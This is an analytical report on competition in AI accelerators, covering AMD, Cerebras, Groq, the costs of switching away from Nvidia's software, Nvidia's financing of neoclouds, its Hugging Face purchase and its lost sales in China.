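A small cloud company gains little by offering the same Nvidia GPUs as everyone else, because it has to wait behind larger buyers and then compete with them on rent. AMD's chips give it something different to offer and may arrive sooner. An MI355X also has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 192 for Nvidia's B200, so a customer who runs a big model for inference may need to rent fewer chips. But AMD's chips have a smaller pool of possible renters, because many AI developers have written their code for Nvidia's software.

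AMD has also helped pay for these purchases. Its venture arm invested in TensorWave and Vultr. In early 2026 The Information reported that AMD had agreed to back a $300 million loan to Crusoe and to rent the chips itself if Crusoe couldn't find customers. Some of this demand therefore depends on AMD's credit as well as on its chips. Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds work in much the same way.

### How Cerebras and Groq speed up inference

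To see what the startups do differently, consider a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each. It takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, the computer has to read essentially all of them. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory, so it can read the whole model about 114 times a second. One user working with one B200 can't get more than about 114 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. (Developers have tricks for getting around this limit, such as guessing several tokens at once and checking them together.)

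GPUs make up for this by serving many users at once. Reading the weights once can produce the next token for a hundred conversations, so the chip's total output is high even though each user waits. Spreading the model over more GPUs also raises the speed, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results.

Cerebras and Groq keep the weights in static memory (SRAM) on the processor, beside the circuits that multiply them. Reading from SRAM is far faster than reading from separate memory, but SRAM takes up much more room. It needs six transistors per bit, whereas HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor per bit and is built in tall stacks.

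Cerebras gets enough SRAM by making a very large chip. Chip-printing equipment limits each die to a little over 800 square millimetres, so Cerebras has TSMC connect the dies across the whole wafer and leaves it in one piece of about 46,000 square millimetres. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM that it can read at 21,000 terabytes a second, over 2,600 times the B200's rate. Every wafer has some faults, which would ruin a conventional chip of that size, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around the broken ones.

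Groq took the opposite approach and used many small chips. Its first chip, which it calls a language processing unit (LPU), had just 230 megabytes of SRAM. Groq's software plans exactly when each piece of data will move from one chip to the next, so hundreds of chips can work in step without waiting for one another. In early demonstrations, the company used 576 chips to run a model with 70 billion weights.

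Both companies could produce several hundred tokens a second or more for each user on models of that size, and Cerebras passed 2,000 in 2024. People notice the difference when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or when a programming agent has to finish one step before it can start the next. Generating 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens a second and five seconds at 2,000.

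Cerebras and Groq get that speed by giving up memory capacity. The trillion-weight model that fits on four Rubin GPUs would need 23 of Cerebras's wafers, or about 4,350 of Groq's original chips. Long conversations need even more memory, because the computer has to store everything the user and the model have written alongside the weights. A customer who wants the lowest cost per token and doesn't mind waiting will often do better with GPUs.

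The chips are also less flexible. Groq's chips can't train models in practice, and its software has to work out a new plan for each model. Cerebras's wafers can train models, and its early customers used them for that, but the company now sells mostly inference.

One advantage of SRAM designs in a shortage is that they don't need HBM or CoWoS packaging, the scarcest inputs in 2025. They use more of TSMC's advanced logic production instead, but that was less constrained, so a startup that can't outbid Nvidia for memory can still get chips made.

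### Cerebras depends on a few customers

Cerebras listed its shares in 2026 and now publishes quarterly accounts. Its third-quarter revenue was $210.8 million, up 55% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Revenue from its cloud service, through which customers rent its machines, rose 265% to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. The company prefers to cite its "core" revenue, which was $230.9 million.

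The two totals differ mainly because Cerebras, like AMD, has given some customers warrants, and it subtracts part of the warrants' value from its revenue as a discount. 24/7 Wall St. puts that deduction at $36.4 million. The totals differ by $20 million, so Cerebras's "core" figure probably adds back only part of the deduction.

Cerebras loses money. 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reports a third-quarter gross margin of 20%, below the 35.7% that analysts expected. That margin leaves about $42 million to cover $266 million of operating expenses. Cloud companies pay for buildings and machines before the rent comes in, which holds the margin down while they expand. Cerebras expects core revenue of $310–330 million in the fourth quarter and $940–960 million for the year, an amount Nvidia takes in in less than a day.

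In the last few years Cerebras has depended on customers in Abu Dhabi. A university there and the technology company G42 together supplied 86% of its revenue in 2025, according to its listing prospectus. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras through 2028, a contract worth more than $10 billion. That is over ten times Cerebras's expected revenue for 2026, so the company will come to depend on OpenAI instead.

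A contract with Microsoft may spread Cerebras's risk a little. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that Cerebras announced the contract alongside its November results and that its shares rose 17%. The chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that revenue from the deal could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Microsoft also buys Nvidia's GPUs, has AMD's Helios racks and designs its own Maia chips. The order suggests that Microsoft wants to add very fast inference as a separate product, and it isn't evidence that Microsoft is replacing GPUs with wafers.

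### Nvidia licenses Groq

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded Groq in 2016. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $6.9 billion. On 24 December Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, and that Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other members of the team would join Nvidia to develop it.

CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion in cash for Nvidia's deal with Groq, nearly three times Groq's September valuation. Axios reported that around 90% of Groq's staff would move to Nvidia. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq may license the same technology to others. Groq still exists as a company, run by its former finance chief, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service. Huang told employees that Nvidia was licensing the technology and hiring people, not buying the company.

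In March 2026 Nvidia introduced the first joint product, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs made by Samsung. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, more than twice as much as Groq's first chip, giving the rack 128 gigabytes. Even so, a trillion-weight model would need eight racks to hold its weights.

Nvidia's solution is to put the LPUs next to a Vera Rubin NVL72 and split the work. The GPUs, with their large memories, read the user's prompt and store the record of the conversation. The LPUs take over part of the calculation for each new token, where the speed of reading from memory matters most. Nvidia claimed that the combination could deliver up to 35 times as much output per megawatt as its earlier systems on very large models at high speeds. Those conditions favour the LPU most, and Nvidia still recommends GPUs alone for slower, cheaper inference.

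### Did a rival gain share, or did Nvidia absorb it?

By the usual measures, Groq took almost no share from Nvidia before the deal. It had sold too few chips to show up in Epoch AI's figures. Customers who want its design will now mostly buy it from Nvidia, and those sales will count towards Nvidia's share, as if Nvidia had absorbed Groq.

Nvidia had long argued that one programmable GPU could handle every kind of AI work, but it is now selling a second kind of processor because GPUs weren't good enough at the fastest inference. Groq's engineers were right about the demand for speed, and competitors such as Cerebras can cite Nvidia's product as proof.

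The price looks high for a company of Groq's size but low compared with the sales it might protect. At its latest rate, Nvidia sells over $460 billion of products a year. One percent of that, $4.6 billion, brings in about $3.5 billion of gross profit at a 75% margin. If the deal keeps Nvidia from losing 1% of its sales each year for six years, it will pay for itself, without counting anything the LPX racks earn.

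The deal consisted of a licence and a set of job offers, which took effect almost at once. An outright purchase of a direct competitor by a company with Nvidia's market share would probably have faced a long antitrust review. Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after regulators objected. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said the non-exclusive licence might "keep the fiction of competition alive".

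Deals like this remove a supplier that could have pushed prices down, but the prospect of a $20 billion payout also gives investors a reason to fund the next startup. In November AMD announced a similar, smaller deal to buy Taalas, a startup that builds a model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. This makes inference extremely fast, but a customer who wants a different model needs a different chip. AMD plans to add the technology to its own products and expects to complete the purchase by the end of the year.

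### The other startups

Among the remaining startups, Tenstorrent's products are the easiest to buy. The company, led by the veteran chip designer Jim Keller, sells accelerator cards to anyone through its website, some for around $1,000. The cards use ordinary graphics memory to avoid the cost of HBM. Tenstorrent also licenses its processor designs to other chip companies. Its cards are popular with developers who want to experiment, but no large AI company has said that it runs its main models on them.

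SambaNova sells complete systems built around its own chip to companies and governments, and runs a cloud service. Intel discussed buying it, then invested instead in early 2026. That February, SambaNova announced its next chip, the SN50, for delivery later in the year. d-Matrix ships Corsair, an inference card that does much of its arithmetic inside the memory circuits. Like Groq's chips, Corsair relies on a small amount of fast on-chip memory, but it also has a larger, slower memory for bigger models.

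Etched had the least to show at the start of 2026. It had raised hundreds of millions of dollars but had not named a customer using its Sohu chip in production. The chip can run only transformers. Etched claimed in 2024 that a server with eight Sohus would replace 160 of Nvidia's H100s, but no outsider had published a test of that claim.

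## What slows customers from switching, and how does Nvidia defend itself?

A customer that finds a cheaper accelerator still has to get its models running on it. Programmers wrote most AI software for Nvidia's chips first, and moving it takes skilled people and time. The cost of moving can cancel out the savings for a company that spends a few million dollars a year on computing, but it is small next to the savings for one that spends billions. Nvidia tries to make staying more attractive to both, and increasingly it also finances buyers that have no plans to design chips.

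### What has to change when a model moves

Any accelerator with enough memory can load a model's weights, so a customer who switches chips rarely has to retrain the model. Most of the work is in the software that controls how the chip uses the weights.

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta created. To multiply two matrices, for example, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program for a particular type of chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, the kernels are CUDA programs. Nvidia supplies a large library of them, and big AI developers write their own for the steps that take the most time.

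AMD designed its programming interface, HIP, to look almost exactly like CUDA, and offers a tool that translates much CUDA code automatically. Engineers then have to tune the result, because AMD's chips differ from Nvidia's in how much fast memory they have and where it is. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium have no close equivalent of CUDA. On a TPU, a compiler called XLA turns the whole model into instructions, and engineers have to rewrite anything they tuned by hand in CUDA.

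Customers who switch also have to divide the model among the chips again. In an Nvidia rack, any GPU can send data straight to any other. Google wires most TPUs in a three-dimensional grid, where each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so a way of dividing the model that works well on one system can be slow on the other.

The last step is testing, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and after billions of multiplications a model may choose a different word. The customer has to run the old and new versions side by side to check that the answers are as good. If the customer had compressed the model's weights into a format that only Nvidia's chips support, it also has to convert them and may have to train the model a little more to recover its accuracy.

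Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, published a detailed account of what can go wrong. In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic found three bugs, two of them on TPUs. In the harder of those two, the compiler did part of a calculation with 32-bit numbers and part with 16-bit ones, and the two parts could give different results for which word was most likely. When engineers corrected this, they removed an old workaround and exposed another compiler fault, which gave wrong results only for some models and batch sizes. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problems, and fixing them all took until mid-September, although the company had been using TPUs for more than two years.

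SemiAnalysis ran into similar trouble with AMD's MI300X, which it spent five months comparing with Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training. It reported in December 2024 that the chip's advantages on paper largely disappeared in practice. Nvidia's software worked as delivered, but AMD's had so many bugs that the testers needed a special version that AMD's engineers built for them.

Large customers can recover the cost of switching much faster than small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a move to TPUs takes 20 engineers six months, at $500,000 a year each, or $5 million in total. SemiAnalysis puts an outside customer's maximum saving on TPUs at 30%. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million a year on Nvidia computing would save $3 million a year and recover the cost in 20 months, while one that spends $1 billion would recover it in about six days. The larger company's main worry is delay,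 since releasing its next model three months late could cost far more than the engineers do. Part of the cost also recurs, because a company that uses two kinds of chip has to tune and test each new model on both.

### Have frameworks and coding agents lowered the cost?

Switching now takes much less work for customers who only want to run a standard model. PyTorch code usually runs on AMD's GPUs with few changes. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models to many users, works on AMD's chips, TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's, so a company that uses it to serve an ordinary open model may not have to write any kernels. Google's engineers mostly use a different framework, JAX, which put off outsiders. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make TPUs run PyTorch properly.

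Google said in November 2026 that TPUs had nearly 100 customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, according to Yicai. A year earlier, Dylan Patel thought about ten outside companies could use them. Some customers may only be experimenting, and Google hasn't said how much computing each one buys, but the number would be hard to explain if the software were still as hard to use as it was.

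Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own, are starting to do the harder part of the job. In January 2026 a developer on Reddit described using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a complete set of CUDA kernels to AMD's software in about 30 minutes. The same month, Tristan Hume of Anthropic wrote that his team had to redesign a hiring test because Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants within the time limit. Applicants had to speed up a program for a simulated accelerator. A shortage of people with that skill is one of the main reasons smaller companies stay on Nvidia's chips.

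The Reddit example was easy, though, because AMD's interface closely resembles CUDA and the agent mostly had to translate. Code for a TPU needs a different design. A program that runs isn't necessarily fast, and an agent that translates kernels wouldn't necessarily have caught a fault like Anthropic's, which was inside the compiler. Nvidia's engineers can also use agents to make CUDA faster.

New research still tends to appear on Nvidia's chips first, as Air Street Press's count of AI papers suggests, so a developer who wants to try last month's idea will usually find CUDA code for it. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, told Yicai that a company could build an efficient chip for a single model, but that this would fix the model and its method in silicon and rule out later improvements. His argument is strong against a chip like Taalas's, which has one model's weights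 built in, but much weaker against TPUs, which Google's customers can reprogram.

The cost of switching has therefore fallen most for inference on common models and least for training new ones.

### A new rack every year

Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year. Its customers can usually run their existing CUDA programs on the new chip immediately and tune them later, so upgrading takes much less work than switching to a rival's chip. These yearly releases also keep raising the standard rivals have to meet.

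The schedule has held so far. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), almost a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Hyperscalers had the new racks in production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028.

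Rivals have sped up too. Google introduced its third and fourth TPUs of the year on 9 November, and Microsoft introduced the Maia 300 in October, nine months after the Maia 200 went into its data centres. Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this the company's biggest bet yet on its own chips, Yicai reports.

Selling whole racks also protects Nvidia, because a customer who buys the GPUs, the links between them and the network equipment as one tested system can't easily replace just the GPUs. Buying a whole rack saves time too, which smaller buyers value most. In October Nvidia introduced the DSX POD, a preassembled block of equipment that can be running 14 days after it arrives. It is meant for sites of around 100 megawatts, well below the gigawatt-scale projects of the largest buyers. The owners of these smaller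 sites are unlikely to design their own chips.

### Letting other chips use Nvidia's links

Nvidia hedges against losing GPU sales with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips connect through its links. If Amazon fills a rack with its own Trainium4 chips, Nvidia can still sell it the links. In August the two companies extended the arrangement to custom high-bandwidth memory, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. In the same announcement, Amazon said it would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, even though it makes its own accelerators. Those GPUs would be worth $66 billion even at $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for a Blackwell B200, or half that if Nvidia is counting each GPU's two dies separately, as it has done before.

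The links between chips are one of the hardest parts of a rack to design. Selling them to Amazon is risky for Nvidia because it makes Trainium a better competitor, and Nvidia gets much less per rack than it would for GPUs. The sale makes sense only if Amazon would have built those racks anyway.

### Customers that build no chips

Nvidia also protects itself by selling more to buyers who aren't trying to replace it. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts there was a large market beyond the hyperscalers, made up of neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies with no interest in custom chips. She expected these buyers to account for roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre business (Fortune, 2026).

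In the quarter to October, these customers bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's products, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, up 71% (Tunguz, 2026, *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*).

Nvidia supports many of these buyers financially, in several ways:

| Type of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts to rent cloud computing and data centres | $102 billion, including $32 billion with neoclouds | Over the life of each contract, minus anything that others take over |
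| Guarantees of partners' obligations | Up to $118 billion | Only if a partner defaults and certain conditions are met |
| Shares in AI startups and neoclouds | $101 billion in August | When it buys the shares; it loses money if they fall |

Tunguz (2026) found that Nvidia was giving customers longer to pay. In the quarter to July, customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion.

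### How the $102 billion works

In these contracts Nvidia is the tenant. In August Kress said that it needed the computing and buildings for its own research, including chip design and the open AI models it publishes. Some of the leases run for up to 20 years, and some start as late as fiscal 2033. Peddie reports that others have terms of about 15 years and that Nvidia expects to pass them on to other companies. A young neocloud may be unable to sign a 15-year lease because the landlord doubts that the company will survive that long. Nvidia can sign instead and hand over the building later, presumably to a company that will fill it with Nvidia's equipment. Buildings with enough electricity are scarce, so a lease can also keep a site away from rivals.

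The $32 billion with neoclouds works differently. Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum amount of a data centre's capacity, according to Fortune. Suppose a neocloud wants to borrow $1 billion to buy Nvidia's racks, and Nvidia promises to rent $100 million of computing a year for six years if nobody else does. The lenders can then count on at least $600 million. If the neocloud finds other customers for all its capacity, Nvidia pays nothing, and under some agreements it gets a share of the rent. If no customers come, Nvidia pays $600 million for computing it may not need.

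At a 75% margin, Nvidia earned $750 million of gross profit when it sold the racks, so it would come out ahead even in the worst case, provided it couldn't have sold them to somebody else. While demand exceeds supply, it probably could have, so the promise has more effect on who owns the chips than on how many Nvidia sells. The timing also makes Nvidia's accounts look better, because it records the $1 billion sale at once but spreads any rent it pays over the next six years.

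These commitments may have stopped growing. Nvidia reported $36 billion in rental agreements with neoclouds in its August filing, compared with $32 billion now, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same contracts.

### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia gives money or credit to a customer, the customer buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the purchase as revenue. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as "something of a central bank" for these customers. The critics worry that Nvidia's revenue makes independent demand look stronger than it is. They also worry that if spending on AI fell sharply, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in customers would lose value and its guarantees would fall due, all at about the same time.

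Kress answered in August that the investments were small next to the business they created and that "our risk is limited", according to Fortune. She expected AI developers to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year and said that if one of them cut its plans, other customers could use the same equipment. According to the analyst Nick Patience, Huang told him in October that Nvidia could ship the equipment elsewhere if a site was late. Redirecting equipment helps if one customer fails, but not if demand falls everywhere, which worries the critics most.

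Nvidia has guaranteed OpenAI's leases on data centres in Ohio and could owe up to $105 billion over 20 years if OpenAI stopped paying. According to Peddie, Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment on the site could bring in $150–200 billion, which would be at least $112 billion of gross profit at a 75% margin. One generation would therefore cover the maximum loss. But the guarantee takes effect in phases, starting in fiscal 2029, and Nvidia will have to sell the equipment to OpenAI, the same customer whose lease payments it is guaranteeing.

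The guarantees don't threaten Nvidia's survival. The full $118 billion is less than two quarters of net income at the rate of the quarter to October, when it earned $65.3 billion, and it would never have to pay the whole amount at once. The more serious problem is that the published figures don't show how many of these sales would have happened without Nvidia's help.

### Tighter terms

On 17 November Kress, by then also interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in supporting neoclouds. Tunguz reports that Nvidia wants operators to bring their own capital and a powered shell, a finished building with electricity but no computers. Kress also said the OpenAI guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and computer purchases are under way. If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells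 out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

Kress called this a clarification, not a change of policy, and the totals partly support her. Nvidia's guarantees rose by $9.5 billion during the quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Dina's *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'* (2026) reports that in October Nvidia was also in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had tried and failed to list its shares.

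Tunguz argues that tighter terms would hurt Nvidia's position, because hyperscalers make competing chips and neoclouds don't. He points out that the share of data-centre revenue from customers other than hyperscalers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the latest quarter. That drop is too small to prove much, and hyperscalers' quick installation of the first Vera Rubin racks could account for all of it. Kress also spoke after the quarter had ended. His argument about incentives is stronger, since a neocloud that can't get Nvidia's backing may look to AMD, which has also guaranteed loans, or to Google, which is already placing TPUs in Fluidstack's data centres.

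### Why Nvidia wants Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open AI models, which anyone can download and run. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 18 days of Nvidia's net income. According to Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, more than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models.

Hugging Face also writes much of the software that developers use to load and run those models, including versions for TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips, so it affects how hard it is to switch chips. Customers can choose by price if a new model works on every chip on the day of its release, but many won't wait if it works on Nvidia's chips a month before the others.

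Huang promised that developers wouldn't need Nvidia's chips to use Hugging Face and that it would continue to support other companies' accelerators. But the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report described in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

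Nvidia is less likely to ban rival chips outright, because that would publicly break its promise. It could do more harm by putting its best engineers on its own chips and letting support for the others fall behind, which regulators would find hard to detect and harder to punish. But the software is open source, so Google, Amazon and AMD could maintain their own versions if they were willing to pay for the work.

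The Justice Department's questions come on top of an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and covers the company's deals, its shares in other firms and whether it has pressured buyers. Officials were also reported in September to be examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq licence to avoid a merger review, and France has its own investigation, Stan writes. These cases affect several of Nvidia's defences, because a regulator could limit its purchases, its investments in customers or its sale of racks and networking together. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

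### Does Huang's exit change what customers buy?

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. According to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, AMD's and Google's chips were already winning converts, and his departure is likely to reinforce the shift. The article's first example is Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres. Chris Miller, a Tufts University historian who wrote a book about the chip industry, also thinks Nvidia's share could slip faster, because its large customers were already developing alternatives (Marketplace, *Leadership shakeup could cost Nvidia its dominance*, 2026).

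Investors seemed to agree. Yicai reports that between 9 and 12 November Nvidia's shares fell by 11%, while AMD's rose by 30% and Broadcom's by 24%. But the resignation explains only part of the gap, because AMD had forecast growth of more than 80% the week before, and other chip companies' shares were recovering from a fall linked to the American midterm elections.

Kerravala reports that Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 growth from 70% to about 75% five days after Huang left, and that Kress said customers and suppliers were "100% behind us". He takes the higher forecast as a sign that the company can run without its founder. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers order some products more than a year ahead, so they placed many of the orders behind the forecast while Huang was still in charge. A customer who decided in November to buy fewer GPUs in 2028 would hardly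 have affected the forecast.

Google's latest TPUs, Microsoft's Maia 300 and AMD's Helios racks were all under development long before Huang resigned, so his exit could at most affect how many of them customers order. Patience expects little to change for customers in the short term but notes that Huang was also Nvidia's chief strategist and dealmaker. Yicai reports that the investor Duan Yongping made a similar point, saying weak management at Nvidia would take three to five years to show.

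The change in leadership probably matters most to neoclouds and AI developers that rely on Nvidia's credit, since Huang had championed those deals. Technopolis News reported that Kress resisted some of them and was behind the cut in the Ohio guarantee. Hyperscalers, which pay for their own data centres, have less reason to care who runs Nvidia as long as the racks arrive on time.

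## What happened in China, where Nvidia's share went quickly?

Nvidia lost most of its Chinese business because of decisions by the US and Chinese governments. The US barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and then the weaker ones it designed as substitutes. When the US relented, the Chinese government discouraged companies there from buying Nvidia's chips. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers took over most of the lost sales.

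### From the H100 to the H20

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced accelerators to China, and planned to refuse most applications. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on the speed of their links to other chips. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, exceeded both. Nvidia slowed only the links and sold the modified chips in China as the H800 and A800. In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on link speed, so the rule covered those chips too.

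Nvidia then cut the calculating speed. The H20, which it began selling in China in 2024, has about 15% of the H100's rated speed, though it has more memory and reads it about a fifth faster. The chip was therefore poor for training but quite good for inference.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well. Nvidia had stocks of the chip, and had ordered more, but could hardly sell them outside China. It took a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April. Its gross margin was 61%, and would have been about 71% without the charge. The loss appeared in the accounts for a quarter that ended less than three weeks after the government's order, because the order applied at once to chips that Nvidia had already made for China.

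### Permission without orders

The Trump administration reversed the ban three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It wanted 15% of the proceeds in return, but by late August it hadn't published a rule requiring this, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia thought it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

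Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20 chips. By then the obstacle was the Chinese government. Regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials were urging companies to avoid it. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's rated speed. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers also needed approval to import them. The first chips shipped only in the summer of 2026, according to *Nvidia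 ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to October, and on 17 November Kress said the shipments had stopped (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, the same assumption it made in February, May and August.

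After Trump intervened, Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). He has long argued for selling to China, but export rules have tightened. A week before his return, the Commerce Department introduced licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. On the day he returned, it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Huang had resigned partly because of revelations about his relationship with Megaspeed's former head.

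### How growth hid the loss

Nvidia has reported its Chinese sales in different ways over the years, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

| Period | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | about $2.9 billion, data centre | about 19% of data-centre revenue |
| Quarter to January 2024, after the second rule | not published | around 5% of data-centre revenue |
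| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion, all products | 13% of total revenue |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | 12% of data-centre revenue |
| Quarter to October 2025 | about $50 million of H20s | 0.1% of data-centre revenue |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion of H200s | 2.2% of data-centre revenue |

Nvidia's annual revenue from China, across all products, rose from $5.8 billion to $17.1 billion between the first and third of those dates, but China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell because revenue elsewhere grew faster.

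The H20 ban showed up in one line of the accounts. In the quarter to July 2025, H20 sales fell by $4 billion and data-centre compute revenue fell by 1%. Nvidia's total revenue still rose 6%, to $46.7 billion, largely because customers bought more networking equipment, so the total did not show the decline.

Nvidia's total revenue has since grown so much that China could hardly change whether it rises or falls. Huang estimated in 2025 that the country could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Nvidia's revenue rose by more than that, $19.6 billion, between its last two quarters.

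Because Nvidia leaves China out of its forecasts, any sales there also make its results look better than expected. Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October and reported $115.8 billion. H200s sold to China account for almost a third of the difference.

### Who took the sales

IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, of which Nvidia supplied 34% and Huawei 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000 (Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026)). Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 chips, and Huawei's rose by about half as many.

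Accelerators other than GPUs, including Huawei's Ascend chips, outsold GPUs in China for the first time. Their shipments rose about 80% to 1.016 million, and Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95% of them, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a note on an investment firm's site. The three makers other than Huawei together accounted for nearly 400,000 chips.

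Alibaba and Baidu run large cloud businesses and design chips partly for their own use, much as Google and Amazon do. Cambricon is a specialist chip designer that sells to others. Its revenue rose from 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) in the first half of 2025. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the country's AI server market.

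### How much computing power is that?

IDC's shares count chips, which differ enormously in speed. Nvidia's 678,000 chips had the combined rated speed of about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or 678,000 H100s if they were all H200s. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of the H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and its newer 950PR has about half in 8-bit. Huawei's 572,000 chips therefore had the combined rated speed of somewhere between 290,000 and 460,000 H100s. Depending on the mix of chips, Huawei supplied three or four times as much computing power as Nvidia, or around half as much.

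IDC's Nvidia figure is also hard to reconcile with the company's own statements. Nvidia forecast no compute revenue from China for those months and hadn't yet shipped any H200s under the new arrangement. At $10,000 each, 678,000 chips would have brought in $6.8 billion. Some may have been distributors' older stock, workstation cards that Nvidia doesn't count as data-centre products, or chips brought in through third countries. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

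Nvidia would have recorded a smuggled system as a sale to its first buyer, so the system wouldn't appear in its China revenue. That revenue also leaves out Nvidia GPUs in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Such rental is often legal, though the November rule adds licence requirements for some of these arrangements. Nvidia's share of the computing that Chinese companies use is therefore higher than its share of sales inside China, but nobody has a good measure of how much higher.

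Executives at Nvidia and Huawei have made stronger claims than IDC's count supports. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. In September 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, although Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

Epoch AI based its Huawei estimate on analysts' counts. The lowest of these, 200,000 chips for all of 2025, looks too low, because IDC put the first half alone at over 300,000.

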